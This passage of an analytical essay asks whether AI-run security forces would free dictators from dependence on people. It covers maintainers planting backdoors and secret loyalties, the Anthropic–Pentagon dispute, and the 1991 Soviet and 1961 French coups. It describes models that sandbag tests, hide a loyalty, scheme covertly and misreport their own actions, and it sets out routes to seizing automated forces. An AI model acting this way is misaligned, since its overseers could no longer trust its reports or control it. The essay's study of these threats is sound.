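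There might be a few dozen keepers, which again supports the weak claim. But a single corrupt keeper could hide an entire plot, whereas a corrupt approver could let through only the occasional action that happened to reach him.

### What the ruler is told

A signature proves that the ruler approved an order, but not that he knew what was going on. Suppose an adviser's system falsely reports that the regiment at the airport has mutinied, and the ruler signs an order to lock its weapons. The plotters have then disarmed the only unit that would have defended him, without needing his key.

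Officials hid bad news from rulers long before computers, but a ruler with several security agencies could compare their accounts. If one AI system reads all the reports and writes his morning summary, anyone who can influence that system can influence all his decisions.

AI might also report more candidly than officials do. It has no career or family to protect, so it lacks a minister's reasons for hiding a failed harvest. It can read every district's report, while a minister reads a summary written by his frightened subordinates. The ruler can also question it at any hour, or ask it the same question in ten different ways, without offending anyone.

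This is a real advantage, but it depends on where the information comes from. If district officials invent the harvest figures, even a candid system will report false ones. It should be most reliable where it has its own sources, such as cameras, satellites and bank records, and least reliable where it depends on what frightened people type in. The ruler could also lose this advantage by having his engineers retrain the system whenever an answer annoys him, because it may then learn to give answers he likes.

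The ruler also cannot just ask the agents what they have done, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did not always report its own actions accurately. The TechRadar contributor advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on logs that the agent cannot reach, made by the system it acted on. The ruler would check the bank's records to find out whether an agent made a payment. He could not learn from such a log whether the crowd his drones dispersed was really armed, and he might have to send someone to ask.

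### When the lock shuts out the right people

A false lockout occurs when a control stops someone who has valid authority. Suppose a lock does this 1 per cent of the time. For a nuclear weapon in storage, this matters only if an order to use the weapon comes during a lockout. If the chance of such an order is 1 per cent a year, independent of lockouts, the chance that a lockout blocks an order is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the same lock controls the police, the ruler is without them for more than three and a half days a year.

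A government can leave a locked warhead in its bunker for a month while technicians look for the fault, and hardly anyone will notice, but few rulers could leave the streets unpatrolled that long. The comparison is not entirely fair to the lock on the police, because a nuclear weapon that fails when needed could lose a war, and an enemy might cause the lockout at the moment he attacks.

Supervising systems also block legitimate users. If the ruler's monitor blocked one action in 47,000, as Anthropic's did, it would stop about six of his 300,000 daily actions, few enough for him to review himself. If it wrongly blocked 1 per cent, it would stop 3,000 a day, far more than he could review. He would have to make it less strict, and it would then miss more plots.

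Some safeguards that suit a warhead could be dangerous on a police drone. If drones disabled themselves after too many wrong codes, as weapons with modern PALs do, anyone who could send them wrong codes could put the police out of action, which might be all a plotter needed.

The same difficulty arises when a ruler shuts his machines down on purpose. In October 2026 NIST and two other American agencies issued voluntary guidance for developers on incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance recommends shutting down the unwanted behaviour and confirming that it is contained before the agents resume work. A developer that follows this advice loses some research time, but a ruler would lose his patrols until an engineer told him it was safe to restart them, and he would have to take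 the engineer's word for it.

He would therefore have strong reasons to weaken his own controls. He might let tokens last for months, give several deputies an emergency override, or switch off a monitor that kept interrupting the police. If Blair is right about the eight zeros, American officers made a similar choice for missiles they never fired. A ruler who depended on his machines every day would be under far more pressure to weaken his controls. He could instead keep enough human police to take over when the machines stop, but he would have to keep them loyal.

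## The people who design, build and repair the locks

The maintainers of an AI system include the people who trained the model, made the chips and wrote the software that checks the keys. They also include the engineer who has to tell a ruler when he can safely restart machines that he shut down because they went wrong. The argument's fourth premise is that no maintainer can disable the system or use it for other purposes. A maintainer can sabotage the system years before an order is given and may have emigrated by the time anyone finds out, whereas a soldier who disobeys does so in front of his officers on the day of the order.

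### What each maintainer could do

The people who train the model have the most opportunity for misconduct, because training determines how the model responds to orders. They could train it to obey somebody else when it receives a certain signal, or to do one kind of task badly. The ruler would have trouble noticing, because inspecting the weights doesn't easily show how a model will behave, and the model might behave perfectly until the signal came. He could replace one trainer fairly easily, but if he dismissed the whole team, the new one would have to keep using the old team's model or train another from scratch.

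Outsiders can only guess how many people are in this position. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they lack significant information about how companies use their most advanced systems internally. According to Forethought, employees of these companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions, some months before the public gets a more restricted version. Being able to use a model doesn't mean being able to change it, so presumably fewer people could plant something in one.

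Chip makers and the people who write firmware (the software built into a chip, which starts before any other) can defeat the locks. Attested hardware signs its reports with a key that the manufacturer installed or vouched for. A manufacturer who kept copies of those keys could make an ordinary computer pass for a sealed one, and the ruler's key service would then send it the key to the weights. The ruler would see nothing wrong, because the signature would be valid. He would also find it hard to replace the manufacturer, because few companies can make advanced AI chips.

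Pakistan reasonably feared that American locks on its nuclear weapons might hide an off-switch, whether or not one existed. Some permissive action links (PALs) can disable the weapon, and the buyer has only the seller's word that nobody else can trigger that feature. Building its own locks would protect Pakistan from the Americans, but its leaders would then have to trust Pakistani engineers, who are much closer to Pakistani generals.

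The companies and technicians who host the machines can cut the power or the network connection, which the ruler would notice at once. They can also attack the hardware to get at the weights, perhaps without his noticing. He can train new technicians in months, but he cannot move a large data centre, so a quarrel with the company that owns it would be more serious than one with its staff.

Whoever signs updates can change the software in every machine at once. The ruler could insist on signing them himself, but he would have to rely on a screen to see what he was signing. Someone who had tampered with the program behind the screen could show him one update and have him sign another, which every machine would accept because the signature was genuine. If he delegates the signing, he can replace a dishonest signer within minutes by revoking the signer's key, but he then has to find out what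 that person has already signed.

People who generate keys can make them guessable. If the program that produces a 256-bit key secretly starts from one of only 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about a trillion, the programmer could try them all in 18 minutes at a billion guesses a second. The key would look as random as a good one. A ruler could generate the key himself by tossing a coin 256 times, but he would still have to type the result into a device that somebody else had built.

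### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government argued in court that one of its suppliers might disable or alter an AI model in military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025, in a version made for national security work. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

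On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a legal status that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons in a memo. He wrote that the company could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

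Anthropic answered that it had no means of interfering. It hands over a finished model and cannot reach the computers that run it or see what the military asks the model to do. The model does not change by itself. To update it, the Pentagon has to replace it with a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test first.

The government did not rebut this evidence, but it changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and the government's lawyers later described the threat as a "poisoned" new version. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. According to Judge Rita Lin, this left only the government's claim that it could not trust the company. On 27 August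 she ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority gave weight to the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one known case, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

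Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the D.C. Circuit majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model afterwards. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law describes.

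On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition also said that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The same day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon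 was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

Neither ruling depends on Anthropic having access to the Pentagon's computers. A ruler can therefore stop the supplier from switching a model off by running it on his own machines, cut off from the supplier, but he still depends on how the supplier trained it, and he will probably want a newer model next year. Lin observed that many of the military's other software suppliers could also slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. She found no evidence that Anthropic intended to do so. The company had stated its restrictions openly, which gave the Pentagon the chance to look for another supplier. A ruler has more to fear from a maintainer who agrees to everything and gives no such warning.

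### What inspection can find

The Pentagon could test each new Claude model before using it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why such tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. Computer scientists have given some reasons why the tests might fail.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how someone could hide a secret password in a computer system by altering its compiler. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. The altered compiler would add the secret password whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. Whenever it translated a new version of the compiler, it would add both this alteration and the instructions for copying it to later versions. The culprit could then delete every trace from the source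 code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but the secret password would still work. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

Checking a program therefore also means checking whatever produced it. David A. Wheeler worked out a partial remedy for compilers in the 2000s. The inspector translates the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. If the two match exactly, the suspect compiler is faithful to its source, unless both of the original compilers carry the same alteration. An AI model is harder to check this way because its weights are not a translation of anything people can read, and repeating the training would be very expensive and might not produce exactly the same numbers.

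Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors in models are practically impossible to find. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, for example loan applications into approvals and refusals. A dishonest trainer can keep a secret key that lets him flip the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, while the model treats all other applications normally.

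"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first applies to any classifier, but assumes that the inspector can only submit cases and look at the answers. It also assumes that digital signatures are secure, because finding the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature. A traitor could therefore hide a backdoor from a ruler with the same mathematics that protects the ruler's orders. In the second result, the inspector sees the whole model and its training data and still cannot find the backdoor, but the proof covers only certain simple ways of training a model and assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard. Both results concern inspectors with realistic amounts of computing power, since someone with unlimited time could try every possibility.

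This does not prove that large language models contain such backdoors, or even that someone could plant an equally well-hidden one in them. The theorem also concerns finding a backdoor, and a customer may be able to weaken one without finding it. For example, the customer can run the model on several slightly and randomly altered copies of each case and take the most common answer, which may spoil a carefully prepared input. But the first result is a problem for anyone who relies only on testing a model's behaviour. If one particular 20-digit number triggers the backdoor, trying every possible number at a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years.

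Inspectors do better when they can look inside a model and its hidden behaviour shows in ordinary use. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a goal it did not disclose. The goal was to get high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, including by catering to their supposed quirks, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Four teams who did not know the goal had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

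Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the teams knew they were looking for something. The goal also affected everyday answers, whereas a tendency to betray the ruler might show only once. Even so, the experiment suggests that a ruler should insist on access to the training data as well as the finished model. The Pentagon's tests of Claude, as Lin's order describes them, compared the model's responses with earlier results and with people's responses, which is closer to what the unsuccessful team did.

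### A loyalty passed from one model to the next

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the system's apparent master. In 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult to build one into a leading model without anyone noticing, because the work required many skilled people. It expected this to change once AI systems could do the research themselves, and it described how a loyalty might then spread:

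1. The head of an AI company replaces his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him.
2. He tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. Those models help to build the generation after that, and pass the loyalty on.
4. The company sells a later generation to the army, which tests it and finds nothing.
5. At a time of his choosing, the head of the company gives the order.

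The decisive step may come years before the army begins its tests, and the models could help to hide it. Forethought suggests that a secretly loyal system might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, work hard to pass the security checks, and give misleading advice to its master's opponents. In one of its scenarios, the head of a government project uses these tactics, and the president's own combat robots surround the White House.

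For a ruler, this makes the head of his AI programme the equivalent of a guard commander. But in 1984 Asad knew which brigades his brother commanded, so he could send other units against them. If some of a ruler's machines were secretly loyal to someone else, he would not know which machines to send.

Repeated copying gives honest inspectors more opportunities to find the loyalty, because it has to escape notice in every generation. If each inspection had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding it, it would have about a 33 per cent chance of surviving five generations unnoticed. But the inspections would probably not be independent, because a method that misses the loyalty in one generation may miss it in the next for the same reason. Five inspections would then be little more likely to find it than one. Forethought worries that the inspectors will also have weaker AI than the company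 they are inspecting, or will not get to see enough of the training data.

A model can also acquire hidden aims that nobody planted. Stix and colleagues warn that companies might unknowingly automate AI research with scheming systems, which covertly pursue their own goals. Such a system could gain access to more and more resources without being detected. If a ruler relied on one for maintenance, interrogating his engineers would not expose its disloyalty, because they would not know about it.

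### Other suppliers, auditors and published designs

Buying from rival suppliers is probably a ruler's best protection against any one of them. Suppose he buys three models from unconnected companies and has his machines act only when at least two agree. If each company has a 5 per cent chance of having corrupted its model, the chance that at least two have is about 0.7 per cent. No single supplier can stop the machines by withdrawing its model, since the other two can still agree. The program that counts the votes becomes the obvious target, but it can be short enough for several people to read in full.

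The three companies may be less separate than they look. They may use the same chips, train on much of the same material and hire each other's staff, and one model may have learned from another's answers. Honest models will also disagree about hard cases, and the machines will then do nothing. A ruler who has only one developer in his country, or who has forced the developers to merge so that he can watch them, cannot use this protection. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to in order to reduce other risks. It is concerned about democracies, but a frightened dictator also has reason to follow this advice.

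Independent auditors can look for what the maintainers have hidden. Forethought recommends that they examine the models, training data and training code. But an auditor with this access could copy the weights or tell a rival about the weaknesses he found, so the ruler must trust the auditors in order to check on the maintainers. Auditors are less dangerous than the trainers if they can read but not change anything, and if they work in a guarded building with no connection to the outside. They might also lie to the ruler, but lying would be riskier if he used two teams and neither knew what the other had found.

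Published designs help more with the lock than with the model. Anyone can examine a public encryption method, and many people with no connection to the ruler will try to break it. If he uses a method that has survived years of these attempts, he needs to trust its inventors much less. He still needs someone to confirm that his chips follow the published design. An open-weight model frees him from a supplier who might withhold the file, but having the whole file does not guarantee that an inspector will find what is hidden in it, as Goldwasser and colleagues' second result shows. Developers who publish weights also often withhold the training data.

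### Machines that maintain machines

A ruler might try to replace human maintainers with AI systems that write the updates, inspect the weights and repair the robots. Anthropic says that Claude already leads about a quarter of the work of building its successors. If AI systems eventually did all of this work, no human engineer would need access to the ruler's machines.

But somebody has to vouch for the first AI maintainer. If another AI system inspected it, somebody would have to vouch for the inspector too, and so on back to a system that people built. Those people could have given that system a secret loyalty, which it could then pass on to everything it maintained. Thompson's altered compiler worked this way, and dismissing the programmer who altered it would not have removed the password.

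The best reply is that the ruler has to trust some model first, but he can choose which one. He could start with an old model that many independent groups had studied, built before anyone knew how to hide a sophisticated loyalty in one. He could use it to check a slightly better model, use that one to check the next, and keep a separate chain of another developer's models for comparison. This would greatly reduce the opportunities for treason.

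Automating this work would also require a weaker system to judge a stronger one again and again. If each check has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, and the checks are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60 per cent. The ruler can't stop after a few steps and keep a model he trusts, because his enemies will go on improving theirs. The checks also run on chips, and the factories that make those chips would have to be automated before the ruler could do without people entirely.

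Automation could still reduce how much the ruler has to trust people. Instead of trusting a succession of human maintainers for as long as he rules, he might have to trust one group once, before it hands over to AI maintainers. If that group was honest and competent, and every later check was right, the fourth premise would be true from then on. But the ruler could not be certain of this. He might no longer depend on anyone and still fear that the last engineers had left a backdoor, or he might feel secure while a retired engineer held the signal that would turn every machine against him.

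### How much the remaining insiders could demand

The fourth premise is false for any system that exists today, so the strong claim fails. The weak claim would still hold if a few hundred maintainers replaced tens of thousands of soldiers. But the smaller headcount may understate how much the ruler still depends on people, because each maintainer could be much harder to replace than a soldier.

An insider's bargaining power depends largely on what the ruler loses if the insider stops working, and for how long. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers who share the work equally, and he can train a replacement in 100 days. When one soldier deserts, the ruler loses 100 days of one soldier's work, which equals a hundredth of a day's work by the whole force. Now suppose machines replace the soldiers and only one engineer knows how to keep them running. If he leaves and the machines stand idle for the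 180 days it takes to find another engineer, the ruler loses 180 days of the whole force's work, 18,000 times as much as he lost when the soldier deserted. The engineer could demand a great deal before the ruler would do better to let him go.

To avoid depending on one engineer, the ruler can employ three who can each do the whole job. None of them can then stop the machines by leaving, but any of them can tamper with the machines alone, so the ruler has three possible traitors instead of one. If he requires all three to approve every change, nobody can tamper alone, but any one of them can block a repair. He faces the same always/never dilemma with engineers as with officers. Requiring approval from any two of the three is a sensible compromise, since one engineer can then neither tamper nor block a repair alone, although two together can do both.

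The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how such bargaining goes when the insider is a company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that he had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over his department. He threatened either to exclude the company or to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael wrote to its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks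 had collapsed.

The Pentagon needed Claude enough to keep using it for a time, but not enough to accept Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could refuse and accept the consequences, but it could not make the Pentagon agree. A sole supplier would have had much more leverage. The case is an imperfect guide to dictatorships, because Anthropic was able to sue the government and won at least once. Anthropic had also spent 18 months being vetted for its security clearance, and a ruler who urgently needed a new supplier might have to skip such vetting.

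A dictator could threaten his engineers with prison instead of bargaining with them, as rulers have often done with experts they couldn't replace. An engineer who merely refuses to work has no troops to protect him. But threats work best when the ruler can check the result, as a guard can check whether a prisoner has dug a ditch. A ruler may not be able to tell whether a frightened engineer has trained a model properly or has left himself a way to take control of it and use the ruler's machines as his own troops.

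The insiders will probably have the most bargaining power while AI can replace most soldiers but few engineers. If AI can later do the engineering too, the ruler can refuse their demands, but he will have nobody left who can independently tell him whether he still controls the machines.

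## Whether a coup need only capture the key holders

A disloyal engineer has to hide something in the ruler's machines before he can turn them against the ruler. A general or a minister could instead try to take the ruler's keys. The argument's fifth premise is that nobody can gain the ruler's authority this way. Testing this premise means asking whether capturing the keys is enough for a coup and whether a coup needs them at all. Soviet plotters took control of their president's nuclear command equipment in 1991, and French generals who rebelled in Algeria in 1961 had a nuclear device within reach, but both coups failed.

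### The Soviet president's briefcase

In August 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. A treaty that would loosen Moscow's hold on the Soviet republics was due to be signed on 20 August, and a group that included his vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and KGB chief set out to prevent it. Near Gorbachev's house, three duty officers looked after a command briefcase, called a Cheget, which he could use to authorise a nuclear launch.

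At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August the plotters cut the connection to Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, along with every other line to the house. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, which draws on a prosecutor's interviews with the officers involved, reports that Viktor Boldyrev, the General Staff's duty officer in Moscow, learned of the fault after five o'clock. He asked someone to look into it and went home. The next morning he was told the cause was "a landslide". Later that day the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had the briefcase flown to Moscow. Gorbachev was without it for about three days.

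Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, also had briefcases. In his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's book, Sokov explains that these briefcases normally let the two men confer with the president but not order a launch. They could also order one if the forces were already on heightened alert and the president's briefcase had been out of contact for a long time. The rule made sense for a war in which an enemy had killed the president, but plotters who had cut his telephone line could use it just as well.

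On the morning of 19 August the plotters put the nuclear forces on high alert for several hours. The order seems to have bypassed the heads of the armed services. The air force commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup, yet staff at the air base near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons onto his aircraft. Sokov concludes that only three people had to collude to take control from the president: the KGB chairman, who ran both Gorbachev's bodyguard and his communications, and the two men with the other briefcases.

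### Whether the briefcase mattered

People who have studied the Soviet system disagree about whether a launch ever required the president's briefcase. The prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that it did not, and that the top generals of the army and the KGB had real control. The Moscow Times explains that the briefcases sent authorising codes, while the military entered separate enabling codes into the launch systems. A Western analyst told the newspaper that the military could physically enable most of the weapons without any authorisation. Tertrais likewise writes that a launch technically requires nothing from the Russian president, and required nothing from the Soviet one. He adds that some claim all three briefcase holders must agree.

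Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, argued instead that a launch needed two sets of codes and the cooperation of many officers in a precise order, so having codes did not give anyone the authority or ability to use a weapon. He thought that taking away Gorbachev's codes made a launch less likely. He wrote within weeks of the coup, before most of the later testimony was available. He may still be right about the officers, because an order to go on alert is much easier to obey than an order to launch.

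Moiseyev's part is also uncertain. *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 22 August 1991) reported that he had supported the coup and that the plotters probably had all the codes. The next day the newspaper printed a correction saying that nobody had established that Moiseyev was a supporter, that Gorbachev said he was not, and that American officials had received conflicting reports. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, which made all three briefcases useless, but he had an obvious reason to say so. Sokov does not know whether Moiseyev or Yazov ordered the alert.

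If Moiseyev was telling the truth, he had more control than anyone with a briefcase, because a person who can change the codes can shut out everybody who only holds them. The same would be true of AI systems, so a ruler would have to protect the power to replace his keys at least as carefully as the keys themselves.

### Why the codes did not win the coup

Nuclear weapons were no use against a crowd in Moscow, so the plotters needed soldiers to take the White House, the seat of the Russian republic's government, where the republic's president, Boris Yeltsin, was leading the resistance. Tanks took up positions around it as ordered. The plotters decided to attack on the night of 20 August, and three young men died in a skirmish at a barricade, but the attack never came. The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1991 a Coup Was Attempted in Moscow* says this was largely because too many commanders refused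 their orders.

Open refusals may have been rarer than that suggests. Yazov himself called off the operation after hearing how large the crowd was. But whether the commanders or the minister held back, the coup failed because people with the power to use force were unwilling to kill their fellow citizens.

Naunihal Singh's theory of coups as coordination games, which Davidson used to explain how a few battalions can defeat an army, fits these events well. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of a coordination game as one "in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Singh argues that plotters win by looking certain to win, and contrasts this with the more familiar views of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. He told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's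 Handbook* that plotters should shut down any broadcaster they are not using themselves.

The Soviet plotters controlled television, which showed *Swan Lake* between announcements. But they failed to arrest Yeltsin, who climbed onto a tank and read out an appeal. Although most Soviet citizens saw nothing of this on television, the soldiers around the White House could see that the plotters had not yet won.

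In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) finds the case studies convincing but the statistics less so. The statistics rest on two patterns: coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them, and more often in countries where earlier coups succeeded. Senior officers might succeed more often because they command more force. The Soviet case counts against that explanation, since the plotters included the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the commander of the ground forces, and still lost. One case can't settle the matter, but it shows that plotters can have the launch codes and the top military posts without having an army that will fight for them.

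### The bomb in the Sahara

The French rebellion began on the night of 21 April 1961, when four generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. They soon had the support of about 25,000 troops. At Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara, scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test, planned for 1 May. Tertrais reconstructs what happened there in a chapter of his book with Sokolski.

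De Gaulle ordered the test to go ahead early. Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, a fellow air force officer who was in charge of the tests, and asked him not to explode the bomb but to "keep it for us". Thiry hesitated for about a day. According to some accounts he sided with the rebels at first, and according to others he was deliberately vague with Challe. He also could not be sure of the soldiers around him, some of whom openly sympathised with the rebellion. The base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise.

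The heavily guarded official convoy to the test tower left empty, and an engineer drove the device's core there in his own small car. Thiry's team set off the device at 6.05 a.m. on 25 April, despite sand winds that would normally have postponed the test. It yielded about one kiloton, though the designers had expected at least six. The rebel generals had given up about four hours before the test. De Gaulle had appealed to the country on television on the 23rd, and the generals had found limited support in Algeria and even less in France.

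According to Tertrais, de Gaulle moved the date of the explosion mainly to show who was in charge, but fear of a seizure at the site did influence Thiry's choice of day. Tertrais finds no evidence that the rebels ever planned to capture the device, and he doubts it was really at risk. He disagrees with the common claim in writing on nuclear terrorism that France exploded the bomb to keep it from the rebels. He also disagrees with the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins, who decided after talking to former French officials that the story was false.

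Capturing the bomb would have been of little military use to the rebel generals. An automatic mechanism in the tower was to assemble it, and they would have had to build a replacement to set it off elsewhere. They could have used the bomb for blackmail, or to show the world that they controlled the Sahara. Tertrais thinks they would have done best to win the coup first and then take over the test site with the rest of the army in Algeria. The generals would have gained control of the bomb by winning people's obedience, and could not have used it as a substitute.

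### When the force comes with the key

In an automated force, control of the keys could be enough to secure obedience. If drones carry out any order with a valid signature, whoever can produce the signature commands them, without having to persuade them that he is winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of a country's military power, whereas other kinds of attack only disable it. They list political subversion, backdoors and instructions planted by insiders as other ways to take over an automated military.

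Part of the Soviet arsenal already worked somewhat like this. Blair told the Los Angeles Times that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union had designed a system that let its leaders bypass the entire chain of command and fire unmanned missiles remotely. The system kept control in the capital but removed the officers who might have refused a reckless leader's order. Wolfgang Panofsky, an arms control expert, said in the same article that people usually worry about losing control of nuclear weapons from below, to terrorists or "a mad battery commander", but the coup had raised the possibility of losing control at the top.

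Suppose the tanks around the White House had been robots that obeyed orders signed with Yazov's cryptographic key. No commander could have refused to attack. The robots could also have acted in the first hours, before the crowd had gathered and while Yeltsin was still at his country house. Yazov might still have lost his nerve, since automation doesn't remove the reluctance of the person giving the orders, but a more ruthless plotter would probably have won.

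Capturing the keys could be enough for a coup, provided that the machines they control can defeat or deter everyone else. If those machines are a small part of the country's forces, human officers still have to guess which side will win, and the plotters still have to persuade them that the coup will succeed. Using robots to seize the palace and the television station would help persuade them.

A ruler could try to protect himself by training his AI systems to be loyal to him personally, so that they would disobey a signed order if they detected that he was a prisoner. But they would then decide for themselves which signed orders to obey, and might reject one he had given freely. His captors would also control much of the information the systems received about him.

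### Coups that leave the keys alone

Plotters can also succeed without the keys if they have some force of their own and can stop the ruler from using his own forces. The plotters against Gorbachev made his briefcase useless to him by cutting its connection, though it stayed at Foros for another day. Against an automated force, plotters could occupy the data centres that run the model, cut their power, or jam the radio links to the robots. They could not give the robots orders, but a few hundred armed men might then be enough to take the palace.

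How well this works depends on what the robots do when they lose contact. If they stop, the plotters can disarm the ruler by cutting a cable. If they continue with their last orders, they may keep guarding the palace, but the ruler can't direct them to a new threat or call them off when they make a mistake. If they accept orders from the nearest officer, that officer becomes a trusted operator. Spare data centres in other cities would force plotters to seize several at once, but each would need guards and technicians.

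Hackers might be able to take over many machines at once. Forethought points out that many military systems might share the same weaknesses, particularly if AI from a single developer had designed most of them in a hurry. An attacker who finds a flaw in the program that checks signatures, or a maintainer with a backdoor, doesn't need the signing key.

A plotter could also use AI to manipulate what officers believe. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army's officers rely on the same AI system for advice. Plotters hack it and have it tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. By Singh's reasoning, this would be more effective than a radio broadcast, since each officer would hear the news from an adviser he trusted and would know that his colleagues were hearing it too. The tactic would work only on humans, so it threatens a partly automated army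 more than a fully automated one.

Finally, a plotter might build his own army. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the technological frontier could build one very quickly if AI greatly accelerated industry. This is much more speculative than cutting a power line, and the ruler might notice the factories.

### A ruler who is captured, ill or dead

Protecting the key does little if plotters can capture the ruler and force him to use it. A signature shows that his key was used, but not whether he used it willingly. He could memorise a second passcode that seems to work but secretly disables the machines. Captors who suspected this could hold his family hostage until the machines had carried out the captors' orders. He could also have the machines wait a day before accepting any change of keys, which would give loyal forces time to free him. But he would then also have to wait a day to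 replace a stolen key.

Impersonation is a smaller danger with a digital key than it was for de Gaulle, who expected his commanders to know his voice. But a machine would accept orders from anyone who had the ruler's signing device and passcode. A fingerprint reader would stop a thief, but not captors who held the ruler as well as his device.

The Soviet plotters exploited the problem of a ruler's illness by announcing that Gorbachev was unwell. If a ruler's authority passes to a deputy whenever he is out of contact, the deputy can gain it by cutting him off. If it never passes to anyone, a stroke could leave the state with machines that nobody can command. Sokov thinks every nuclear state has this weakness to some degree. Its leader must have central control, but the system also has to work if an enemy kills him.

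After the coup, the Soviet government moved the leaders' bodyguards from the KGB to a separate service under the president, and in December Yeltsin set up another agency for government communications. A repeat of the plot would then have needed four people instead of three. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian expert on nuclear policy, later proposed giving the prime minister one of the military's briefcases, because he was supposed to be second in command but had no means of acting in that role. The government ignored the proposal.

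A ruler's death is simpler to handle than his illness because nobody has to decide whether he has recovered, but he must prepare for it. If he gives his successor a working key, the successor can use it before he dies. If he leaves the key in a safe, he has to trust whoever guards it. Even well-organised governments can neglect such arrangements. In December 1963, soon after Lyndon Johnson became president, the director of the White House Military Office found that nobody had updated the president's identification codes in six months.

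### Dividing the key

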